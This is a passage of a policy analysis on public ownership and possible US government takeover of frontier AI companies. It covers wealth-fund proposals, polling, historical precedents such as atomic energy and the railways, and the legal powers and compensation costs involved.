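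Apertus shows that a public model is possible, but it does not refute Lockwood, since Schneier on Security concedes that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest private models on performance. A school or a benefits office may not need the most capable model, and an open public one could set a standard there for price and transparency, but it would put much less pressure on frontier companies. Those companies could also keep training and releasing whatever they liked, unless Congress adopted both the regulation and the public models that the Vanderbilt paper proposes.

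### Wealth funds and public stakes

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would use a one-time tax to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund like Norway's or Alaska's (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 18 June 2026). Newsday reports that a company would owe the tax once its annual AI sales reached $200 million. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders had no official cosponsors at the launch, according to Fortune (2026).

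Sanders prefers stock to a tax on profits because he thinks the stock is worth far more. A company that spends all its revenue on data centres has no profits to tax, yet its shares may already be worth a trillion dollars. A shareholder also gains automatically if the company grows, whereas Congress would have to keep adjusting a tax.

OpenAI's version is voluntary and much smaller. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Donated shares would start the fund at no cost to taxpayers, though the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold them, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). By July, newspapers were reporting that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 per cent stake in the company. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence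 Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats the document as advertising by a company facing stronger rivals and an approaching share sale.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, is more sympathetic to small stakes, though he sees the same self-interest. Giving up 1, 2 or 5 per cent might cost an AI company less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. He thinks the public should get something in return for the computing, energy and contracts it provides, but he wants a separate fund to hold the stake passively, with little or no voting power. The money could pay for retraining or public compute as well as dividends.

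### What 5 per cent buys

Suppose an AI company is worth $1.3 trillion, a round figure between OpenAI's value in its autumn funding round and Anthropic's at its share sale. A 5 per cent stake would be worth $65 billion, or about $190 for each of the United States' roughly 342 million residents. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value each year, the rate in Sanders's example, each resident would receive $9.50 a year.

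| Public holding | Value of holding | Per resident | Per resident each year, at a 5 per cent payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 value, $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at its autumn 2026 value, $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 |
| 5% of a company worth $1.3 trillion | $65 billion | $190 | $9.50 |
| 5% of Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $219 | $11 |
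| Sanders's fund, with half of all the largest companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |

The March figure comes from a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). The last row is consistent with the senator's promise of more than $1,000 for everyone. All these values depend on share prices that could fall sharply, and a government that sold a large stake at once would probably push the price down.

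Paying dividends to the public can also reduce the public's power over the companies. A fund gets cash only when the companies pay it dividends or it sells some of its shares. If Sanders's fund raised the whole 5 per cent annual payout by selling shares, the public's holding in each company would shrink from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten years.

A 5 per cent stake without votes gives the public no say over training or release, and even if the stake carried votes, the other shareholders could outvote it. Shareholders also rarely make these decisions directly, since they elect the directors, who appoint the managers who plan the training runs. Sanders deals with this by asking for equal representation on each board as well as half the shares. The public's directors could then block a release that came before the board, but they could not push through a safety measure that the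 other half opposed. They might also never hear about a risky experiment inside the company.

### Owner, customer and regulator at once

Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but think public shareholding would give the state a reason to protect the companies. If a public fund owned half of Nvidia, the fund's managers would want the company to sell more chips, just as private investors do. Officials might relax rules or discourage competition to keep the share price up. In Schneier on Security, they point to Norway, whose wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but has not steered them towards greener policies. They argue that dependence on those companies has instead held back the government's own action on climate. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect favourable policy worth more than the shares.

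The paper recommends taxing the companies and running a public option instead. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has proposed a tax on the energy that data centres use, and others have suggested taxing tokens, the small units of text that models process. But taxes create some of the same conflict, because a government that taxes AI profits or use also collects more when the industry grows. The conflict is probably worse with shares, because a tough new rule could cut the value of a public fund by billions in one afternoon.

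Kalash would separate the state's roles, so that the ministry that regulates or buys AI would not hold the shares. Antitrust and liability law would apply in full, and government contracts would stay open to competitors. He is especially worried about speech, so the state would have no power to use its shares to influence what a model says. These are sensible protections against an official who wants to misuse the stake. They would do less to limit pressure from voters who receive a yearly cheque and want it to grow. They also give up the democratic control that Sanders wants, because the fund would have no influence it could use to slow the company down.

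A public stake could lead to a bailout if a company ran out of money, because ministers might find it hard to let the company fail when every citizen owned part of it. Techdirt asks how the government would keep the public from "holding the bag" if the market dropped. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true in that the fund would have paid nothing for its shares, but its value and dividends would still fall. Kalash wants the terms to rule out automatic rescue and guaranteed contracts from the start, but a later Congress could change those terms, and would be under most pressure to do so in a crash.

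Public ownership may not make the companies accountable either. Schneier on Security cites American public employee pension funds, whose legal duty to earn returns outweighs any wish to use their shares for the public good. Under Sanders's bill, a voter who disliked a new model would have to hope that the president and Senate had chosen commissioners who agreed, and that their directors would act. The Vanderbilt paper concedes that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and calls for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI. Lockwood reasonably asks why such rules should apply only to public AI, since if they worked, they would protect people whoever owned the model.

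### What Americans tell pollsters

The most direct evidence of public support comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June about a bill that would "require" AI companies to put half of their shares into a fund belonging to the public. Of the 849 people told that "a Senator" had proposed the bill, 69 per cent supported it, though only 21 per cent strongly. Of the 841 told that the senator was Bernie Sanders, 64 per cent supported it.

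That five-point difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error for each half is about four points. But the party results suggest that Sanders's name mattered to Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of Republicans supported the bill when told it came from an unnamed senator, and 48 per cent when told it came from Sanders.

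TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* describes the poll as asking whether companies should be "forced" to hand over stock, which was not the wording. But the article is right that redistribution tends to poll better as a general idea than as a specific policy. The poll question mentioned no costs, such as the lost investment that critics predict, and offered no alternatives. Support looked weaker when pollsters did offer alternatives. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults published in July, respondents could choose as many of seven policies as they liked. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 per cent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend.

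Neither survey asked about full nationalisation. A September poll of Democratic voters did ask about "public ownership and operation" of AI, and found far more support than opposition, according to Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026). The article's author, who favours nationalisation, commissioned the poll, and its results don't measure the views of Republicans or independents. The Washington Times (2025) reports on an older poll that was not specifically about AI. Plymouth Union Public Research conducted it on 22 August 2025, as the government was acquiring part of the chipmaker Intel, and found that 62 per cent of Americans thought the government "should have a stake" in national security firms that receive taxpayers' money.

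In the June survey, government authority was more popular than public ownership. Among respondents, 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk", including 80 per cent of Republicans. When asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49 per cent chose the government, 15 per cent the companies, and 35 per cent were not sure.

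## What do past cases of state-controlled technology show?

The US government has controlled important technologies before, with very different mixes of ownership and authority. It owned the atomic bomb and the plants that made it. It ran the railways for 26 months while shareholders still owned them. It has long bought bombers from private companies, and it paid for the network that became the internet before commercial carriers took it over.

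| Case | Owner | Who directed the work | How state control ended or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, from 1942 | The state | The army, then a civilian commission | Congress allowed private reactors in 1954; weapons stayed with the state |
| Railways, 1917–1920 | Shareholders | A federal director general | The companies got their lines back |
| Bombers, from 1940 | Shareholders, though the state paid for many wartime factories | Company engineers, to the air force's requirements | Orders fell after the war, and the companies sold airliners freely |
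| Internet, 1966–1995 | The state paid for the network, mostly over leased telephone lines | Defence officials, then a civilian science agency | Commercial carriers replaced the public backbone |

### The bomb and its civilian owners

The United States began work on the atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and continued after Germany was no longer a rival. Aschenbrenner recounts in Situational Awareness that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research, and that his colleague Leo Szilard thought government slowness had delayed the project by at least a year. After the army took charge in 1942, it had a working bomb in less than three years, partly because the government paid for several ways of making bomb material at once, before anyone knew which would work. The government owned the plants, but DuPont built and ran the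 plutonium reactors and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos.

Secrecy kept the Manhattan Project out of the newspapers, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed the bomb's design to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Military discipline also didn't make the laboratory especially safe. Two physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after separate accidents while running experiments by hand on the same plutonium core.

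After the Second World War, Americans argued over whether the military should control atomic energy. According to the Nuclear Museum, the War Department drafted a bill that would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over its further development. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that most Manhattan Project scientists opposed the bill and many became political activists to stop it. Congress compromised and gave the work to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent.

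The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the state more control than most plans for AI would. It made the Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission had to pay just compensation to anyone who already held such material. Transferring mined uranium generally required a licence. But private contractors could run the state's plants, and the commission had to supply independent researchers with material, though never enough for a weapon.

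The military kept some influence over the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. A military committee could object to the commission's decisions and, if the secretary of war or the navy agreed, take the matter to the president. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, the commission held almost the entire stockpile under Truman because of fears that the military might use it prematurely. From Eisenhower's time the armed forces had custody of nearly every weapon but still needed presidential authority to use one, so civilian control came to depend on that authority rather than on custody.

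### Private reactors and a compromised regulator

The US government's monopoly on civilian nuclear power lasted only until 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute both the monopoly and its end to Cold War calculations. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian reactors, so a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build them and gave industry access to technical data it had been asking for.

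Companies were slow to invest in nuclear power. Reactors were certain to cost much more to build and run than coal plants, and participants at a 1957 industry symposium saw little prospect of quick profits for a decade. By August 1955 only five companies or groups had announced plans for plants, though this was more than the Atomic Energy Commission had expected. Two Democrats in Congress thought the federal government would move faster and proposed in 1956 that it build six pilot plants, each to a different design, but Congress narrowly rejected the proposal.

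The 1954 Act also made the commission responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power, and protecting the public from it. Walker and Wellock, who were official historians at the agency that inherited the commission's safety work, conclude that these jobs were incompatible in one agency. Their best evidence comes from tests of emergency cooling in 1970 and 1971. In a small model of a reactor that had lost its coolant through a break, about 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the result did not prove that existing plants were unsafe. But the commission tried to keep the result quiet, and even withheld it from the congressional committee that oversaw its work, partly because the commission was seeking support for a new type of reactor.

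The news got out anyway and damaged the commission's reputation. In 1974 Congress split it into two agencies, one for research and development and one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for safety. The old commission's safety staff had often imposed requirements that the industry fought, though.

### Two readings of the Atomic Energy Commission

James Erwin, of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, calls the US Atomic Energy Commission "a cautionary tale against nationalization" in his article for The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He was responding to a 2023 proposal for the government to own AI infrastructure and private companies to operate it. In his account, the commission put weapons ahead of electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and discredited nuclear energy so badly that the public eventually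 turned against the industry.

The charge about testing is serious because a secretive agency was judging the safety of its own weapons programme, and people living nearby could not check what it told them. Erwin's economic argument is much weaker. He thinks peaceful reactors could have made electricity almost free, a hope that the commission's chairman also voiced in 1954 and that Walker and Wellock dismiss as "a flight of fancy". Most of the disputes over reactor safety came after 1954, when private utilities owned commercial plants, so they are better evidence against having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power than against public ownership.

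Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes nationalising AI for similar reasons but takes his examples from other industries. One is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to deal with the board's problems, had warned that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public's interest with that of existing companies. He concluded that only abolishing the board would help consumers. The history of nuclear regulation fits Kahn's warning well. But the airlines were private too, so Thierer's example shows how regulation can go wrong in a privately owned industry.

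An article in The National Interest (2025) draws almost the opposite lesson from the 1954 Act, arguing that one clear, central set of federal rules helped American companies to innovate and lead. Even if that is right, it supports regulating private companies, since the Act ended the government's monopoly.

The better defence of state control comes from nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and no private group has ever had one. An essay from CIRSD, an international affairs think tank, credits nuclear policy with "decades of widely effective global governance". State ownership of dangerous nuclear material probably helped keep it from criminals and ambitious companies.

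US state control of nuclear technology could not stop other governments from building the bomb. The Soviet Union and Britain both had it within seven years of the 1946 Act. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer rivals. Sharing civilian technology may also have helped the bomb to spread. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States.

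In 1964 Congress let American companies own nuclear fuel under licence, and this did not lead to private ownership of nuclear bombs. The licences, guards and inspections therefore seem to have mattered more than who owned the fuel.

### Railways under federal direction

The railways are the closest American precedent for taking over a large industry that already had customers. By late 1917, war freight had clogged the eastern lines. Loaded wagons stood at the ports waiting for ships, and government departments had marked so much freight urgent that the label meant little. Competition law discouraged the companies from pooling their equipment, and the federal regulator had held down their charges for years, leaving many short of money. President Wilson took control that December under a power Congress had granted in 1916. This gave him a firmer legal basis than President Truman had when he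 seized the steel mills in 1952.

Shareholders kept ownership of the railways, and the government paid each company a rent based on its average operating income over three earlier years. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, directed the network. He pooled wagons, ordered standard locomotives, and stopped shippers from loading freight until its destination could handle it. The congestion eased within months, although the end of a very harsh winter also helped. McAdoo also raised wages, and higher charges did not cover the costs, so the government lost more than $1 billion during federal control.

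Secrecy hardly mattered when the federal government controlled American railways, and the effect of federal control on safety is hard to judge. The deadliest train crash in American history killed about 100 people near Nashville in July 1918, during federal control. But the immediate cause was a crew's mistake on a single-track line, and similar mistakes had caused fatal crashes on private railways.

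The law limited federal control of the railways to 21 months after the war formally ended. McAdoo asked for five more years, and the railway unions wanted the state to buy the lines. Congress agreed to neither, and the companies took their railways back in March 1920. The return was fairly easy because the shareholders still owned the railways, so the government had nothing to sell.

McAdoo's successes came from making better use of existing trains and track. A government could similarly pool the compute of several AI companies. His record is weaker evidence of whether officials would choose good research projects.

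### Bombers, airliners and the internet

The air force needed long-range bombers that no airline would buy, so it paid Boeing to develop them. Aschenbrenner notes in Situational Awareness that the wartime B-29 cost more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing remained private, but the government supplied the requirements, most of the money and many of the factories. The first B-29 flew in 1942 and the type was in combat by 1944, but this rapid development compromised safety. In 1943, a prototype with an engine fire crashed into a Seattle meat-packing plant, killing everyone aboard and about twenty people on the ground.

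Security at the factory could not protect the B-29 once it was in use. Several came down in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Soviet engineers copied them almost part for part. An AI company would lose more if its model's weights leaked, because a thief could copy the model in hours without building anything.

Aschenbrenner reasonably presents Boeing's later 707 airliner as military technology passing into civilian use, since the company had learned to build large jets by making bombers. But Boeing also risked about $16 million of its own money on the prototype that led to the 707, before the air force agreed to buy a tanker version. Wartime control loosened as orders shrank, though the air force has continued to decide which bombers it wants. Contracting also didn't preserve competition. The United States had 51 major aerospace and defence contractors in the early 1990s and has about five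 now.

The internet began because the Defense Department wanted the researchers it funded to share scarce computers. The department planned the network, ARPANET, from 1966 and connected the first machines in 1969. Officials chose the projects, and universities and a private engineering firm did most of the work. They published their technical standards, so secrecy did not slow them down. The same openness weakened security. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and disabled perhaps a tenth of the connected computers.

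Erwin argues in The Hill that the Pentagon delayed the internet by as much as 17 years by limiting ARPANET to its own contractors. He counts from 1966 to 1983, when a common language first linked the separate networks. But the Pentagon paid for that common language, and in the early 1970s it tried to hand ARPANET to the telephone company AT&T, which declined. Erwin would have a better case against the National Science Foundation, which ran the main public network from the mid-1980s and long restricted commercial traffic on it.

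Commercial carriers had taken over the internet backbone by 1995. R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* says the United States and Europe were on roughly equal footing at the start of the digital era, and attributes the later American lead to the freedom to innovate. State funding and that freedom may both deserve credit, because the state paid for the network when companies saw little profit in it, and private firms found most of its uses. Satellite communications developed differently, through Intelsat, which many governments owned jointly.

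### How closely AI resembles the bomb

Of the four cases, the bomb comes up most often in debates about AI. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many critics think the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful, but she argues that the differences can be informative too, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail if applied to AI.

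In 1942 the federal government could direct the Manhattan Project because it was the only funder. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Frontier AI is mostly privately funded, so to direct AI companies now, the government would need a law, a contract they want, or control over something they cannot do without.

In 1945, only the US government could build an atomic bomb, and the next to succeed was the Soviet government. By contrast, several companies in the United States and China can now train AI models at or near the frontier. A US government monopoly on AI would not stop the Chinese developers, just as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not stop Soviet physicists.

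**Knowledge.** Neither technology began in secret. Scientists published the discovery of fission in 1939, and the US Army released a general account of the Manhattan Project days after Hiroshima, though the engineering details stayed secret for longer. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in 2017. AI companies now keep many of their best training methods secret, so a government would still have something to protect, but open-weight models make finished systems public as well as ideas. Secrecy would probably not delay rivals for long. Toby Ord, in a study that Hatz reviews, argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans that leave safety research until just before the most powerful systems arrive. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's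 proposal that a national project use part of its lead to work on safety.

Chips are the best argument for comparing AI to nuclear technology. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, since both need an input that is hard to produce and that governments might be able to regulate. Chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, because some steps in making them depend on a single company. Large data centres are also hard to hide, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out.

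But uranium goes into the bomb, whereas chips process data during training, and the trained model can then be moved off them. Border officials can detect uranium by its radiation but have no such way of finding chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that, unlike fissile material, model weights can spread without physical limits once someone gets access to them. Physics also fixes the minimum amount of material a given bomb needs, while better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI capability. Controlling chips might therefore slow new training runs, but it would do much less about existing models.

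**Civilian market.** Congress created the nuclear monopoly before civilian nuclear power existed, so hardly any company lost a product and there was little private property to pay for. Frontier AI already brings in billions of dollars a year, and businesses worldwide have built it into their work. A state monopoly would have to interrupt these uses or keep supplying them. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to follow a government project, as they followed the bomb and the B-29, but civilian uses of AI are already here before any such project.

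Overall, the comparison supports controlling chips much better than it supports a second Manhattan Project. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, thinks the analogy "breaks down rather quickly". But in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), he also argues that AI policy could use some of the original project's surviving institutions, which now belong to the Department of Energy.

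### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about regulators carries over best to AI, because it depends on incentives rather than physics. An agency that had promised the president a superintelligence by a certain date would have strong reasons to play down a worrying test, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its cooling experiments. Public ownership would not remove those reasons, so a state AI project would need a separate safety body with the right to see every result and report it to Congress. The project's secrecy would make that right harder to use.

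The railways offer a useful model for emergency control. Congress set limits on government control in advance, paid the owners and let them keep their property. These terms could also work for AI companies, though an AI company is harder to give back than a railway. Its researchers may have left, and officials who have copied its model weights could keep the copies.

Two sources of state power over earlier technologies apply poorly to AI. The air force could shape bombers because it was their only American customer, but AI companies have many other customers. The government could tolerate a good deal of public knowledge about the atomic bomb because nobody could build one without fissile material, but with AI it would have to guard the finished model.

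Chemical weapons may be a better guide than nuclear ones because the chemical industry, like AI, is a huge private business with many civilian uses. The treaty that bans chemical weapons requires inspections of the industry and tracking of the ingredients used to make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that researchers see this focus on ingredients as a strong analogy for controls on compute. Governments did not have to nationalise the chemical industry to enforce these rules, but they did need companies to open their plants to inspectors.

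## Could the United States government take over an AI company?

President Wilson could take control of the railways in 1917 because Congress had already given him the power. No law clearly gives a president the same power over an AI company today. Officials can make an AI company fill government orders first, stop it selling to some customers, or shut it out of federal contracts. A president would almost certainly need a new act of Congress and an enormous sum of money to own or run the company, and its researchers might still leave.

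### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* explains that Title II of the original 1950 act let the president requisition materials, property and facilities. Congress let Title II, the part closest to nationalisation, lapse in June 1953. Title I is the main power of compulsion still in force.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. The first gives government orders priority over other orders. Agencies use it routinely, including for software, and it would get the Department of War the same Claude as everyone else, but sooner. The second lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires, and make companies accept contracts they don't want. Officials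 used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, but they have hardly used it otherwise, so its limits are unclear.

Those limits matter because Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic. One possibility is that he wanted the existing Claude without the contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, since the weights would not change. Anthropic could reply that those restrictions were part of the service, and that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone.

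The regulations give Anthropic some help. A company may normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both grounds. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation favours the government in this dispute, though neither side is certain to win. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points out in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government has used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, or to make it produce something it considers unsafe. A court would therefore have almost no precedent to follow.

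The other possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing. This looks much more like ordering a new product, and the Act does not clearly say that a company must make one. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court has held that officials need clear permission from Congress before they claim vast powers. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York also refused to make Apple help investigators unlock an iPhone, though the government relied on a much vaguer law in that case, so its position under the Defense Production Act would be stronger.

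Ordering a company to retrain its model also raises a free speech question that no court has settled. If a company's choices about its model's outputs are editorial choices, an order to change them might force the company to express views it rejects.

Even a valid order might be hard to write. The blogger jhallard, who has a few years of technical experience at an AI company, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that officials would want a model that was as intelligent as the existing one but never refused requests. Researchers don't fully understand how intelligence and refusals are related, so nobody could specify the product in advance as they could a ventilator.

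A company that received an order would probably obey under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. The threat of an order may be enough to make a company comply. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth did not need to win in court if the legal uncertainty made Anthropic give way.

The Act might be more useful against a company's suppliers. Hastings-Woodhouse's idea that a president could monopolise compute relies on the allocation power. But the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical to defence and not otherwise obtainable without serious disruption. A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit such control to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. That would be long enough to delay rivals by a generation of models, but not to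 exclude them permanently.

Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that it lapsed for ten months in 1990–91 and again in the autumn of 2025. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs only to 11 December 2026. Even so, presidents have had little trouble keeping the law in force and have steadily widened its use. Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that both parties now use the law to subsidise favoured industries in the name of an ever broader idea of national defence.

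### Powers to exclude, block and keep secret

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Department of War exclude a supplier from sensitive systems and require the department's contractors to do the same when they work on those systems. The supplier can lose a lot of business, but the designation cannot make it hand anything over. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, expected the courts to reject the designation Hegseth announced against Anthropic. The formal notice was much narrower than his announcement, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. The designation was also hard to reconcile with the threat to use the Defense Production Act, because officials were calling Claude too risky to buy while also calling it so essential that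 they might have to compel its sale.

**Export controls.** Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. In January 2025 it extended this to the weights of the most advanced closed models, though the Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule. Sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign employee inside the United States also counts as an export, which would greatly affect an industry with so many foreign researchers. A strict enough rule could cut a company off from most of its overseas customers, but it would not give officials the right to run the company. Export controls also generally don't cover weights that a developer has already published.

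**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Since OpenAI has Emirati investors, a president might argue that the Act covers the company. But freezing property does not transfer ownership to the government. The Act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the Act, so it is unlikely to accept a much broader reading.

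**Secrecy.** Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can forbid an inventor to publish or patent an invention whose disclosure might harm national security. More than 6,000 of these secrecy orders are in force. But officials issue them on patent applications, and AI companies keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them. Officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, controls or paid for. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because Congress made their design secret by law even when a private citizen works it out. Congress could pass a similar law for AI training methods but has not done so.

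### The steel mills and the need for Congress

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills without Congress's approval. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. The companies' managers kept running the mills under federal direction. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

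Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman's order had neither basis. His role as commander-in-chief did not entitle him to seize private factories at home. Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which held that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group, because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

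Title II of the Defense Production Act was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952. His lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions and called its procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. A president who seized an AI company now would be in a weaker legal position in this respect, because Congress let Title II lapse in 1953. The president would probably argue that superintelligence is a graver emergency than a steel strike, but Truman lost even though he claimed an emergency during a war.

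One seizure power that survives is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If a company refuses, the president may take possession of its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. A government lawyer could argue that model weights are an article and a data centre is a plant. But the power covers only what the armed forces ordered, so it would be a poor basis for taking control of a company's research and civilian sales.

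A clear new law would solve the *Youngstown* problem. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than a plan. The Congress that meets on 3 January 2027 will have Democratic majorities in both houses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By mid-November the party and its independent allies had won at least 55 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto any bill that passed. A takeover law would therefore need support from both parties, which is easiest to imagine after a disaster.

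The courts might also be too slow to protect an AI company. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks after Truman seized the steel mills, and the owners got them back in working order. In eight weeks, officials could copy an AI company's weights and read its research, and a later ruling that returned its offices and computers would not undo that.

### What compensation would cost

The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation even if Congress authorised the takeover. Courts usually measure this by market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. That price reflects investors' hopes for the company, so the government would have to pay for them too.

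| Company | Value in autumn 2026 | Share of a year's federal spending | Multiple of the 2027 defence bill | Yearly interest if borrowed at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | 21% | 1.4 | $60 billion |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 18% | 1.2 | $50 billion |
| Both | $2.75 trillion | 39% | 2.6 | $110 billion |

The table assumes federal spending of $7 trillion a year. The defence figure is the $1.07 trillion recommended in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Google's AI work has no share price of its own, so a court would have to estimate its value, and Google would dispute the result.

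The United States could borrow this much, as it did for Covid relief, and it would receive a business in return, but the price has been rising very fast. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in February 2026. Nine months later it was worth about four times as much. A crash would make a takeover cheaper, but the government could not count on saving money by causing one, because courts setting compensation generally try to disregard changes in value caused by the project that the property is being taken for.

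Temporary control would cost less than ownership, but the government would still have to pay. It seized coal mines during a strike in 1943, and the Supreme Court later made it cover one small company's $2,241.26 in operating losses. After the army took over an Omaha laundry for more than three years, the Court held in 1949 that the owner could also claim compensation for lost customers. An AI company whose customers moved to rivals during a federal takeover could make the same claim for a much larger sum.

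Officials might instead take only a copy of the weights and leave the company in business. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so copying the weights could also be a taking. But compensation depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains. The loss might be modest if the company kept its own copy and the government kept the weights secret, but it could be close to the value of the model if the weights leaked from a government computer.

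Regulating an AI company is far cheaper for the government than taking it over. Courts rarely make the government pay when a rule lowers the value of a business without taking it, even if the loss is large. A law that let officials block a release might cost Anthropic's shareholders billions without costing the Treasury anything. This gives governments a strong financial reason to prefer soft nationalisation.

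### What a takeover would capture

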